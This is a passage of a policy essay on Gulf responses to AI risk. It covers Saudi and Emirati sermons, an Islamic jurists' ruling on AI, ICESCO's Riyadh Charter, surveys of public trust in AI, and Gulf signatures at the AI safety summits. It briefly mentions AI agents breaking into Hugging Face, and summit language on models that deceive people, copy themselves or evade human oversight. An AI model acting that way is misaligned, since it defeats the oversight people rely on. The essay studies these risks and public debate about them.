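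Borrowing therefore explains the 2023 principles better than deliberate avoidance does. Either way, an official who uses these documents will think of AI risk as something each organisation can list, score and assign to a manager, and nobody is responsible for assessing the total risk to the country.

Critics could make more use of these documents than they have. A Saudi journalist could ask Humain whether it has registered with SDAIA, which badge it has earned, and what its strategy is for stopping a system that doesn't work as required. All three questions come from SDAIA's own text, so the journalist could present them as support for official policy. Asking them in print would be a small but real domestic contest over safety, and no Saudi newspaper is known to have tried it. Fear may be the reason, but a journalist would also need to have read a checklist at the back of a technical document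 and to care about the answers, and the kingdom has no campaign group whose job is to send journalists that checklist.

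## Friday sermons, legal rulings and charters: religious guidance on AI

Muslim men have a duty to attend Friday prayers, so preachers reach a large part of the Gulf's population every week, whereas few people read the checklists in SDAIA's documents. Preachers can also call something dangerous without test results or leaked files. Religious bodies could therefore have brought up the risk of losing control over AI in countries where campaign groups can't.

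Between September 2024 and December 2025, an organisation of Muslim states launched a charter on AI in Riyadh, jurists meeting in Doha issued a ruling on it, and the Saudi and Emirati authorities each devoted a nationwide sermon to it. These texts mostly focus on duties and leave out machines that escape control, which fits the religious explanation. But governments were involved in all of them, so theology may not be the reason for this focus.

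### Who chooses the sermon

In the UAE, the General Authority of Islamic Affairs, Endowments and Zakat sets one sermon for every mosque. An April 2026 sermon was titled "Whoever betrays our nation is not one of us", according to Gulf News' *Mosques to deliver unified message underscoring nation loyalty*. It urged worshippers to report anything that might threaten national security, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE Friday sermon calls on public to report acts harming national security* (2026). The authority's *Proposed Titles for Friday Sermons* (2025) gave the public a month to propose subjects, so a worried resident could have suggested AI that nobody can stop.

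Saudi preachers have somewhat more freedom because they write their own sermons, but the minister of Islamic affairs can set the subject and the main points. Okaz published his order that all preachers speak about AI on 25 July 2025.

Governments also influence fatwas, which are jurists' answers to questions about Islamic law. A 2010 Saudi royal decree restricted public fatwas to the Council of Senior Scholars, whose members the king appoints, and others with royal approval. The UAE has an official fatwa council. Oman's grand mufti, Ahmed al-Khalili, is unusually outspoken on political questions, but he too holds a state office. Many Shia Muslims in the Gulf follow senior jurists in Iraq or Iran, whom no Gulf ministry controls.

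When the Gulf's ministers of Islamic affairs met in Kuwait in October 2025, they discussed both AI and "intellectual security", according to Lokmat Times' *UAE calls for AI-balanced vision in religious affairs*. Gulf officials usually use "intellectual security" to mean protecting people from extremist ideas. Omar Al Darei, who chairs the Emirati authority, told the meeting that AI is a reality people must embrace with a balanced vision, according to The Tribune's *UAE calls for AI balanced vision in religious affairs*.

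Official religious speech is therefore aligned with the state, much like the press. A preacher who does not mention loss of control over AI may be following his beliefs or his ministry's sermon outline, or he may never have thought of it.

### What the texts permit and fear

The Emirati sermon is *The Blessing of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the authority issued for 5 December. The ruling is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The entries for the charter come from accounts by its main sponsor, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), chiefly *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024).

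| Text | Issuer | Permits or encourages | Forbids or requires | Fears | Machines escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi order for sermons, July 2025 | Minister of Islamic affairs | Beneficial use, as thanks to God | No forgery, impersonation or slander | Deepfakes, false news, fake fatwas | Not among his four points |
| Emirati sermon, December 2025 | General Authority of Islamic Affairs, Endowments and Zakat | Learning about AI and teaching it to children | Checking AI's answers; no use for corruption or harm | Laziness, wasted time, misuse | No |
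| Resolution 258, May 2025 | International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Developing and using AI | Six conditions | "Potential harms", without examples | No, though two conditions could apply |
| Riyadh Charter, September 2024 | ICESCO and SDAIA | Wide adoption, especially in education, science and culture | Human control, accountability, compensation for harm | Falling behind, loss of originality, damage to the family | Human control is one of the principles ICESCO describes |

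### AI as a blessing

Both sermons start from the idea of subjection (*taskhir*). The Saudi minister and the Emirati authority both quote a verse saying that God has subjected everything in the heavens and on earth to human beings. The Emirati authority adds the idea of stewardship, that God has made people his successors on the earth and tests them through what he has given them. Under these two ideas, people may use a powerful technology but are answerable for how they use it.

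Most of the Emirati sermon gives religious approval to AI. It describes AI as a fruit of the mind God gave to humans, so worshippers should learn about it, teach it to their children and keep pace with its rapid progress. The authority presents this as part of the Quran's command to seek knowledge. Optimism about development usually appears as economic policy, but the sermon makes it a religious duty and leaves no obvious place for someone who would rather slow AI down.

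The authority's sermon also covers worshippers' duties to their rulers. Its first half ends with a verse commanding obedience to God, the Prophet and those in authority. In the second half, preachers credit the country's "wise leadership" with turning AI into a blessing and tell worshippers that they have a duty to thank their leaders and pray for them. A worshipper who accepted this might feel that criticising the government's AI plans was ungrateful to God as well as to the president. This is probably the clearest way official religion could discourage people in the country from challenging those plans, and it doesn't depend on any belief about the end of the world.

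A critic of AI could still draw on the same sermon. The authority calls AI a trust that people must handle faithfully and tells them to keep checking its output. A closing prayer asks God not to let technology become "a door to harm or tribulation". The authority applies the advice about checking to individuals using AI at work, though a preacher could easily extend it to a ministry that lets AI agents make decisions unsupervised.

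The Saudi minister gave his preachers a narrower outline, about gratitude and lying. Ahmad al-Bu'ali spoke on the same theme on the same Friday, so he was almost certainly following the order. He added several dangers that the minister had not listed, including unemployment, weaker thinking, invasion of privacy and the use of AI in war. He also urged parents to teach their children to use these technologies without becoming slaves to them. The outline evidently allowed preachers to raise other worries, so al-Bu'ali could probably have mentioned machines escaping control if he had feared it.

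Al-Bu'ali told worshippers that however far these technologies advance, they are weak, created things that do not know the unseen, cannot harm or benefit anyone by themselves, and remain subject to God's will. His point seems to be that nothing acts independently of God. A theologian can believe this about a virus and still avoid infection, so the belief does not rule out a threat to humanity from AI. A few minutes later, al-Bu'ali asked God to protect his listeners from epidemics and earthquakes, which in his theology are just as subject to God's will.

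Both sermons date from 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, when there was less reason to think about loss of control than there is now. They also can't represent religious guidance in Kuwait, Qatar, Oman or Bahrain.

### The ruling from Doha

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence) is a Jeddah-based body of jurists from the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its resolutions influence other jurists but do not bind courts or governments. The academy met in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025 under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2025). Its president, Saleh bin Humaid, sits on the Saudi Council of Senior Scholars and preaches at the Grand Mosque in Mecca (UNA, *Sheikh Dr. Saleh bin Hamid convened the meeting*, 2025).

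The jurists ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default. They set six conditions:

1. The purpose of creating, using and funding it, and its outcomes, must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information, as well as public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
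6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

They didn't explain how to apply any of these. They recommended specialised symposiums and a study of whether AI could have legal personality, meaning its own rights and duties, as a company has.

If someone asked a jurist whether a company may build a very capable system that nobody could switch off, he would presume that it may, then look for a reason to forbid it. The purpose might be lawful, such as curing diseases. The requirement to avoid harm is harder to satisfy. Jurists have long treated a saying of the Prophet, "no harm and no reciprocating harm", as a general principle of law, and they usually give avoiding harm priority over gaining a benefit of similar size.

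A jurist would also consider the aims of Islamic law (*maqasid al-sharia*). The classical list, from the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111), names five things the law exists to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Scholars already apply these aims to AI. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) uses them to judge faked images and recordings, which can destroy a person's dignity. By this reasoning, human extinction should worry a jurist far more than deepfakes do, because it would end all five.

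The difficulty is deciding how probable a harm must be before jurists forbid what leads to it. Jurists let farmers grow grapes, even though somebody may turn them into wine, because the wrong is remote, but many forbid selling weapons during civil strife because the wrong is likely. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, more than 10%, falls between remote and likely. A jurist could draw on classical law to argue that a danger most experts can't measure is too speculative to justify a ban, or that a 10% risk to every human life is intolerable, whatever the benefit.

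Another argument doesn't depend on probability. According to *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), Islamic ethics requires that every morally significant act be traceable to a responsible agent who answers to God. A machine can't answer to God, so its makers and users have to. If they build something they can neither predict nor stop, its acts become much harder to trace to a responsible person. That is a good reason to forbid such a system even if it never kills anyone. It may also be a reason for caution about giving machines legal personality, which a company could try to use to shift blame onto them.

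No Gulf jurist is known to have issued a ruling on such a system, perhaps partly because rulings are slow. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* points out that they take months or years, and that no Islamic scholarly body has a standing mechanism for tracking AI's capabilities. The academy's symposiums might help, but they are not a permanent committee.

The first condition could matter more in the Gulf than it first seems, because the academy included funding in it. Qatar hosted the session and later invested in Anthropic. A Qatari could cite the resolution and ask a jurist whether it is lawful to finance a company whose own researcher gives such odds. There is no sign that anyone has asked, but asking respectfully might be less risky than writing a newspaper column.

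### The Riyadh Charter

ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation based in Rabat, launched the charter with SDAIA at a summit in Riyadh on 11 September 2024, according to ICESCO (2024). Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that all 53 member states approved it. ICESCO can't punish a state that ignores the charter.

ICESCO explains that existing charters claimed to be universal but ignored local cultures. Its own charter mainly covers education, science and culture, and the conditions under which people may use AI to produce and share knowledge. Its most original principle, truth and authenticity, addresses those conditions. At the launch, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, worried about human creativity, original research and the role of the family, and promised a committee to monitor AI. Given this scope, the drafters had little reason to write about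 an AI agent escaping from a laboratory.

ICESCO did know about the more dramatic dangers of AI. Its list of models begins with the Asilomar principles, which mention superintelligence. In its own account of the charter, ICESCO describes a principle of "precautionary prudence" and another of human control over AI systems. A Saudi writer could use either to argue for slowing down.

ICESCO later described the principles differently. When it signed an agreement with SDAIA in December 2025 to put the charter into practice, ICESCO (2025) listed seven headings, including fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. These closely match SDAIA's own seven principles, perhaps because SDAIA had helped to finalise the charter. Prudence and human control may still be in the charter under these headings, but they no longer stand out in ICESCO's summary, and officials who read only the summary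 would miss them.

The fear AlMalik expressed most strongly was of falling behind. In his preface to ICESCO's account, he warned that the Islamic world might receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. The follow-up has the same emphasis. Leaders MENA reports that SDAIA's spokesman presented an index that will measure countries' readiness and progress in adopting AI.

The charter and the Doha ruling are linked. ICESCO (2025) reports that AlMalik was rapporteur of the academy's session on AI, chaired the committee that drafted its decisions, and presented the charter there. Senior scholars called for the academy to include the charter in its final recommendations, but the academy's resolution on AI records only that it reviewed the charter. A later publication of the charter, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), presents the Doha session as an endorsement.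 Both texts might have restrained AI, but Saudi Arabia's AI authority, which promotes AI, co-wrote the charter, and the official who promoted the charter then led the drafting of the religious ruling.

### The argument from divine control

An outsider might expect devout people to dismiss extinction by AI because they believe that God decides when the world ends. None of these texts contains the full argument, but it would go roughly like this:

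1. God alone decides when human life on earth will end, and nobody else knows the time.
2. Certain signs must come first, such as the appearance of the Dajjal (a great deceiver, comparable to the Antichrist) and the return of Jesus.
3. These signs have not appeared, and there must be people alive to see them.
4. Therefore no machine will wipe out humanity before then.
5. Therefore nobody needs to take precautions against it.

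Most Muslims would accept the first premise, which the Quran clearly supports, but it doesn't rule out AI, war or disease as the means by which God ends human life. The second is also widely accepted, but Muslim writers have disagreed greatly about what the signs are and how literally to read them, so the third is open to dispute. A believer who thinks the signs have begun, or that AI is one of them, has a religious reason to fear AI more.

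Some popular writers take this view. Aaj News' *Islamic perspective* (2025), from Pakistan, lists AI among the upheavals that might be bringing Judgment Day closer. IHRC's *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, published in Britain, focuses less on AI going rogue (loss of control) than on one man using it to carry out catastrophic plans (misuse). Neither article comes from the Gulf, but Fawzia Rashid's Bahraini column about a "satanic system" shows that religious language can heighten alarm there too.

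Even for someone who accepts the first three premises, the fourth step rules out only extinction. If humanity must survive until the signs appear, AI can't kill everyone before then, but it could still kill a billion people. Muslims have lived through plagues and massacres without concluding that such things were impossible.

The last step is the weakest, because Islamic thought has paired trust in God with precaution since its early days. In a well-known saying, the Prophet told a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. When the caliph Umar turned back from a plague in Syria, a companion asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree, and Umar replied that he was fleeing from one decree of God to another. Aaj News recounts that when a man asked the Prophet when the Day of Judgment would come, he replied, "What have you prepared for it?"

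Gulf governments acted on this reasoning in 2020, when they closed mosques to slow the spread of Covid-19, with the approval of senior clerics. Saudi Arabia also restricted the hajj, one of Islam's central duties, to a small number of people already in the kingdom. Belief in divine control didn't prevent these measures, so it can hardly explain why the same authorities say nothing about controlling AI. People of any religion would find the danger from AI less urgent than the pandemic, because it is still a forecast and the pandemic was already killing people.

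### Muslim critics outside the Gulf

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, makes a religious case against the way companies are developing AI. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, he compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who helped keep a tyrant in power by making ropes and staffs look alive. He also compares AI companies to the maker of the golden calf, who persuaded people to melt down their valuables for an idol that seemed to make a sound. In his comparison, the companies melt down humanity's books and art to make machines that seem to speak.

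Chaudhary thinks AI only simulates agency, and he doesn't expect it to rebel. In his view, people exaggerate what AI is while its owners gain power over everyone else. His remedy would still be awkward in the Gulf, because he wants people to be able to refuse AI, individually and collectively, without suffering for it. Al Darei, the Emirati official, described AI as a reality that people must embrace. Both men speak as Muslims, so Islam alone can't explain the difference. Al Darei represents a government that has invested heavily in AI.

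Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* (*haram* means forbidden) goes further on extinction. It argues that influential people in American science and technology expect artificial creatures to replace humanity, and it treats this as a real danger to Islam and to everyone else. Muslim writers therefore make religious arguments about extinction, but those who do so at length seem to publish outside the Gulf, where no ministry vets their work.

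Qatar would be a natural place in the region for such a debate. Hamad Bin Khalifa University has a research centre for Islamic law and ethics, and Mohammed Ghaly, one of its professors, has written about what makes work good in the age of AI. That subject is closer to jobs and dignity than to catastrophe, but many ethicists in Europe and America study it too. The university's partnership with Qai could give scholars better access to the people building AI, but it could also make the scholars more reluctant to criticise.

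### What believers think

These texts show what officials and jurists chose to tell Muslims, not what worshippers believe. Nobody seems to have asked people in the Gulf whether their faith makes AI catastrophe seem less likely, and surveys of trust in AI don't measure this. In the UAE, the state writes the same sermon for worshippers from dozens of countries with different religious traditions, and many residents are not Muslims, so the sermon is a poor guide to what people there think.

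A survey could separate religious belief from other reasons for indifference. Researchers could ask respondents how likely it is that a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system will kill a large part of humanity within 50 years, and whether governments should prepare for each. If devout respondents dismissed all three, that would support the argument from divine control. If they worried about pandemics and nuclear war as much as less devout respondents did but dismissed AI, the cause would more likely be something they had heard about AI, perhaps in a sermon that called it a blessing.

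## What surveys say about trust in AI in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar

Worldwide, religious people worry more about AI than others do. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covered 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Among those who called religion important in their daily lives, 34% thought AI would mostly harm people in their country, compared with 21% of those who did not. Religious people were still less optimistic when the foundation compared only people with internet access and higher education. The poll covers every religion, so it is a weak guide to Gulf Muslims, but it does not support the idea that faith makes people indifferent to AI.

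Surveys can help show whether people are quiet about AI because they are content or because they are worried but unwilling to say so. The best figures come from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where people trust AI much more than Americans do but are about as concerned about its risks.

### What the Melbourne researchers asked

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the research. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states included. The researchers recruited slightly over 1,000 people in each country through online panels, which are lists of people who have agreed to take surveys.

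The researchers asked each person about one of four subjects, chosen at random: AI in general, AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, or AI that helps managers choose staff. People rated how willing they were to trust it on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. Anyone who chose one of the top three points counts as trusting AI. Medical AI was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, so the overall figure depends partly on which examples the researchers picked.

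Respondents separately rated how optimistic, excited and worried they felt about AI, and anyone who answered "moderately" or more counts as having the feeling. A person can therefore count as both excited and worried, and many do. In the 17 surveyed countries that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classes as emerging economies, including both Gulf states, 82% felt optimistic, 74% excited and 56% worried.

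### As concerned as Americans, and more hopeful

The table gives average scores on the researchers' scales, followed by two percentages. Higher scores mean more trust, larger expected benefits or greater concern.

| Country | Trust (1 to 7) | Expected benefits (1 to 5) | Concern about risks (1 to 5) | Benefits outweigh risks | Safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 55% | 68% |
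| UAE | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 53% | 68% |
| Egypt | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 61% | 67% |
| India | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 55% | 73% |
| China | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 69% | 69% |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 49% | 37% |
| Singapore | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 47% | 52% |
| UK | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 37% | 33% |
| US | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 35% | 29% |

Levels of concern about AI are nearly the same across the countries in the table. People in the Gulf states differ from those in the United States and Britain in how much good they expect from AI and how well they think the authorities have it under control.

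KPMG and the University of Melbourne also published short summaries for individual countries under the title *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the Saudi summary, 62% of respondents were willing to trust AI, and 21% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The figures were 65% and 25% in the UAE, and 41% and 45% in the United States. Yet 75% of UAE respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and half had experienced or observed some.

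In most countries people worried most about cybersecurity or losing contact with other people. Saudi Arabia was one of five countries where job loss came first or tied for first, along with China, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Saudi readers would probably be interested in a debate about AI and employment. General complacency about AI therefore seems a poor explanation for the lack of domestic debate, at least about ordinary harms such as unemployment.

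### No question about catastrophe

None of the surveys discussed here asked Gulf residents about extinction or loss of control. Gillespie and colleagues gave respondents a list of 13 risks, of which the closest were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use". The World Risk Poll came closer, because Gallup's interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" before asking whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years. A "mostly harm" answer could presumably reflect either fear of losing control over such machines or fear of losing a job to them.

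The trust question is about relying on present systems, so high trust doesn't show that people think a catastrophe unlikely. Hubinger, who fears extinction from future models but considers current ones low-risk, could truthfully tell a pollster that he trusts AI. Nor does distrust show that people think a catastrophe likely. An American who distrusts chatbots because they make silly mistakes may find the idea of a machine taking over the world ridiculous, while an engineer in Dubai who is impressed by them may find it easier to believe.

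The researchers also finished their fieldwork about 18 months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and no later survey of the Gulf seems to measure what people thought of that incident or of the September 2026 warnings. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. Asking the same question in the Gulf would require little more than a translation and an official permit.

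### A thousand people in the UAE

The UAE summary calls its respondents "Emiratis", but citizens are only about a tenth of the population, so a survey of residents may contain very little information about citizens.

If a UAE sample of 1,000 people matches the population, it includes about 100 Emiratis. For percentages near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points for the full sample and 9.8 for the Emiratis. If 65 of the 100 Emiratis said they trusted AI, the true figure among all Emiratis could easily be anywhere from 55% to 75%. The survey would probably miss a noticeable difference between Emiratis' and foreign residents' enthusiasm for AI. To get a 3-point margin for Emiratis, a pollster would have to interview about 1,000 of them.

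Saudi Arabia is a better case because citizens make up roughly three-fifths of its population. A sample with the same share would include about 600 Saudis, giving a margin of error of about 4 points. The demographic table gives sex, age and education for each country but not nationality, so the real numbers could be quite different.

These margins also assume that the pollster drew people at random, and an online panel isn't a random sample. KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) applies its figure to all residents in the headline, but the text below attributes it to respondents, all of whom had joined an internet panel and completed a long questionnaire on a screen. Such people are more likely than a construction worker to have tried ChatGPT.

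The panel was also very well educated, as 82% of the UAE sample and 74% of the Saudi sample had university degrees. Two-thirds of UAE respondents were men, which is less of a problem than it looks because so many of the country's foreign workers are men. A more serious problem is that the researchers offered the questionnaire only in each country's own language or in English, so a Bangladeshi labourer who reads neither Arabic nor English could not take part.

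Gillespie and colleagues found that the pattern of differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. This makes comparisons among respondents more credible, but the adjustment can't reveal the opinions of people who were never on the panel.

The exclusion of poorer migrants probably exaggerates Gulf trust in AI but doesn't fully explain why it is higher than American trust. The public-relations firm Edelman (2026) interviewed people online in late 2025 and found that trust in institutions was 20 points higher among high earners in the UAE than among low earners. If the Melbourne panel represents only half the country's adults and the other half trust AI 20 points less, the national figure would be 55% instead of 65%, still well above the American 41%.

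### Agreeing with everything

Some of the Gulf answers are hard to reconcile. In Saudi Arabia, 60% of respondents agreed that AI regulation is needed, as did 57% in the UAE. Yet in both countries 68% agreed that existing safeguards are adequate, and a majority agreed that there is already too much regulation of AI. India and Egypt were the only other countries where a majority agreed that there is too much.

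The three opinions are compatible, since a person could want some rules in principle and find the present ones sufficient but bureaucratic. But many respondents were probably thinking of other countries, or agreeing with whatever statement was in front of them, as people in surveys often do. Saudi Arabia has no law specific to AI, and 59% of UAE respondents didn't know of any AI rules in their country. In the UAE, 62% also worried that AI was manipulating elections, although voters there have little to decide. The tendency to agree would inflate the figure for adequate safeguards, because respondents answered that question by accepting or rejecting statements. It matters less for trust and concern, which they rated on separate scales.

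Fear could have a similar effect, because saying that safeguards are inadequate criticises the government, while saying that AI worries you does not. The table fits this quite well, since Gulf respondents are about as concerned about risk as Americans but far more satisfied with safeguards. However, Indians are even more satisfied with their safeguards than Gulf respondents are, and Nigerians (70%) are slightly more satisfied. People in both countries often complain loudly about their governments, so fear can't be necessary for this result.

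Pollsters face restrictions as well. Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that Gallup could not ask people in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China about discrimination. Pollsters might also be unable to ask whether the government could lose control of its AI.

Political scientists use list experiments to measure how many people hide their opinions in surveys. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, and the rest see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is moving too fast with AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks of the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with an average of 2.1 statements and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Comparing that figure with the share who agree when asked directly shows how many people hide their opinion.

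Surveys in other authoritarian states have overstated support for the government by varying amounts. List experiments in Russia in 2015 suggested that direct questions overstated support for Vladimir Putin by less than 10 points, while some in China found a gap of about 25 points in support for the regime. Subtracting 25 points from the Gulf figure for adequate safeguards would leave 43%, the average across all 47 countries. The gap found in China may not apply to a question about AI in the Gulf, but the calculation shows how much the result could depend on how candidly people answer.

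List experiments need many respondents. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, an experiment with 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. With only the 100 Emiratis in the earlier example, the margin would be almost 40 points, too wide to be useful.

### Promotion, personal use or a wider habit of optimism

Across the emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are only slightly above the emerging-economy average, and Egyptians, Indians and Nigerians are more trusting than people in either country. Official promotion is an obvious explanation for the optimism in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, since both governments have spent years telling people that AI is good for them, but the higher trust in Egypt, India and Nigeria is the main objection to it.

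"Emerging economy" is a loose category, though. It includes Nigeria, where 79% trusted AI, and Poland, where 41% did. It also includes the UAE, whose income per person is close to Britain's. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may seem more useful in places where it fills gaps, such as a shortage of doctors, but Abu Dhabi isn't such a place.

An older survey also shows that income can't fully explain why Saudis were so positive about AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned people online in 28 countries in late 2021, and Voronoi's *Visualizing Global Attitudes Towards AI* sets the results beside each country's income. In Saudi Arabia, 76% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 49% in Hungary and 48% in Poland, which were somewhat poorer, and 53% in Spain, which was richer. The same survey found that 73% of Saudis trusted companies that use AI,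 about twice the share in America or Britain, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022).

That survey took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against the idea that people in the Gulf like AI because they use it so much. Personal experience surely contributes now, though. In the Melbourne study, 86% of UAE respondents had experienced or observed benefits from AI. Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities* (2026) reports that in a 2026 Edelman survey of 16 countries, 59% of UAE respondents used AI to manage their health, compared with 35% overall. Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution* also notes that 73% of UAE respondents and 66% of Saudi respondents thought they had the skills to use AI appropriately, compared with 36%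 in Britain.

But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and use doesn't reliably produce trust. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, none of them in the Gulf. In those countries, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Optimism also fell in emerging economies. The share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks dropped from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. Gulf opinion may have moved the same way, but there is no earlier Melbourne survey of the region, and Qualtrics' *The percentage of people who agree that AI has more benefits*, a ranking for 2024, still uses a 2022 figure for Saudi Arabia.

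As an explanation for trust in AI, general confidence in institutions fits the evidence better than use of AI does. Edelman (2026) averaged the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and charities for its Trust Barometer. The UAE scored 80 and Saudi Arabia 73, compared with 47 in the United States, 44 in Britain and 38 in Japan. Across the 24 countries in both this survey and the Melbourne one, the correlation between trust in institutions and trust in AI is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Gillespie and colleagues found a related pattern among individuals, where, of the four influences they modelled, confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations behind AI had the strongest link with trusting it.

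People in the UAE are also unusually hopeful in general. According to Zawya's *UAE shows greater resilience amid global turn inward*, 63% were optimistic about the future, while worldwide only 32% believed the next generation would be better off. This is unsurprising, since many residents moved there for a better salary. Someone who thinks the country is well run and life is improving will probably expect its AI projects to go well too, even without a campaign about AI. Official promotion may still work indirectly, by persuading people that the government is competent. Caution and a habit of giving favourable answers could also raise reported trust in both the government and AI, and these surveys can't separate those effects from real confidence.

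The World Risk Poll complicates these findings because it ranks countries in almost the reverse order of the Melbourne study. In 2021, 67% of Finns expected AI mostly to help people in their country, but Finland had the lowest average trust of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study. People in western and central Africa were more likely to expect harm than help, but Nigeria had the highest average trust in the Melbourne study. In the Middle East as a whole, about a third of people expected AI mostly to help and about a third expected it mostly to harm.

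The two surveys are three years apart and used different questions, but the choice of respondents probably explains part of the difference. Gallup also interviewed people without internet access, and only 28% of them expected AI mostly to help, compared with 44% of those who were online. The optimism reported in emerging economies may largely be that of their educated, connected residents. In the Gulf, these are also the people most likely to read or write newspaper columns about AI.

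### Qatar, Kuwait and a better test

Qatar is not in the Melbourne study, the Edelman index or the 2021 Ipsos survey, so evidence about trust in AI there is thin. Emirati figures are a poor substitute, even though the two countries have similar incomes and shares of foreigners. Qatar University has a survey institute that has interviewed citizens and migrant workers separately, so the country could produce much better data on this subject than its neighbours have.

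Kuwait would make the best test of whether official promotion of AI affects public trust in it. Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret (2025), in *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape*, interviewed 39 Emirati and Kuwaiti officials and examined 62 public documents. They describe a strongly pro-innovation message in the UAE and a cautious one in Kuwait, where worries about privacy helped to slow AI projects. They note that no comparative study has measured how such differences between Gulf states affect citizens' trust.

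A researcher could put the same questions to 1,000 Emirati and 1,000 Kuwaiti citizens, including one on whether people might lose control of AI. Differences of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If Emiratis were far more optimistic, the promotion of AI would be a strong candidate for the cause, though greater trust in their government might also explain the difference. If Kuwaitis, who have not had a decade of slogans about AI, were just as optimistic, the slogans would matter less than most outsiders assume.

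## Gulf governments at the AI safety summits

No pollster seems to have asked people in the Gulf whether humans could lose control of AI, but two Gulf governments have acknowledged such risks in writing. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined 26 other countries and the European Union in accepting that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or not. At the Seoul summit six months later, they also accepted that such models might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. Both statements are stronger than anything in SDAIA's ethics principles or the UAE's charter on AI.

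### What each state signed

Britain hosted the first summit, which produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ministers at the next summit issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The statements from all four summits are political, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

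| Summit text | Gulf signatories | Strongest wording on catastrophe or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional"; "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Severe risks from models able or inclined "to evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | UAE | None; a general reference to "questions of safety" |
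| New Delhi, February 2026 | Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None; a reference to AI's "potential security aspects" |

The wording became milder because the hosts changed the summits' focus. Britain had called its summit to discuss safety, while France gave more attention to energy, jobs and public-interest AI, and India gave more to sharing AI's benefits. There is no sign that Gulf diplomats asked for softer language.

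Saudi Arabia signed the two summit texts that were strongest on catastrophic risk, but it is not on the list of Paris signatories. A government that disliked talk of catastrophe would have done the opposite, staying away from the early summits and signing the later texts. Saudi Arabia's reasons for not signing in Paris are unknown, but the United States and Britain did not sign there either, so its absence from the list hardly indicates indifference to AI.

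Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain signed none of the four summit statements. Their absence from Bletchley means little, since Britain invited only a small group of countries. Paris and New Delhi were much larger, and 90 countries appear on the final New Delhi list, so the three governments probably could have joined. They may have seen no benefit in it. Signing seems to have committed countries to little, since Iran, Israel and the United States are all on the New Delhi list and were at war within ten days of the meeting.

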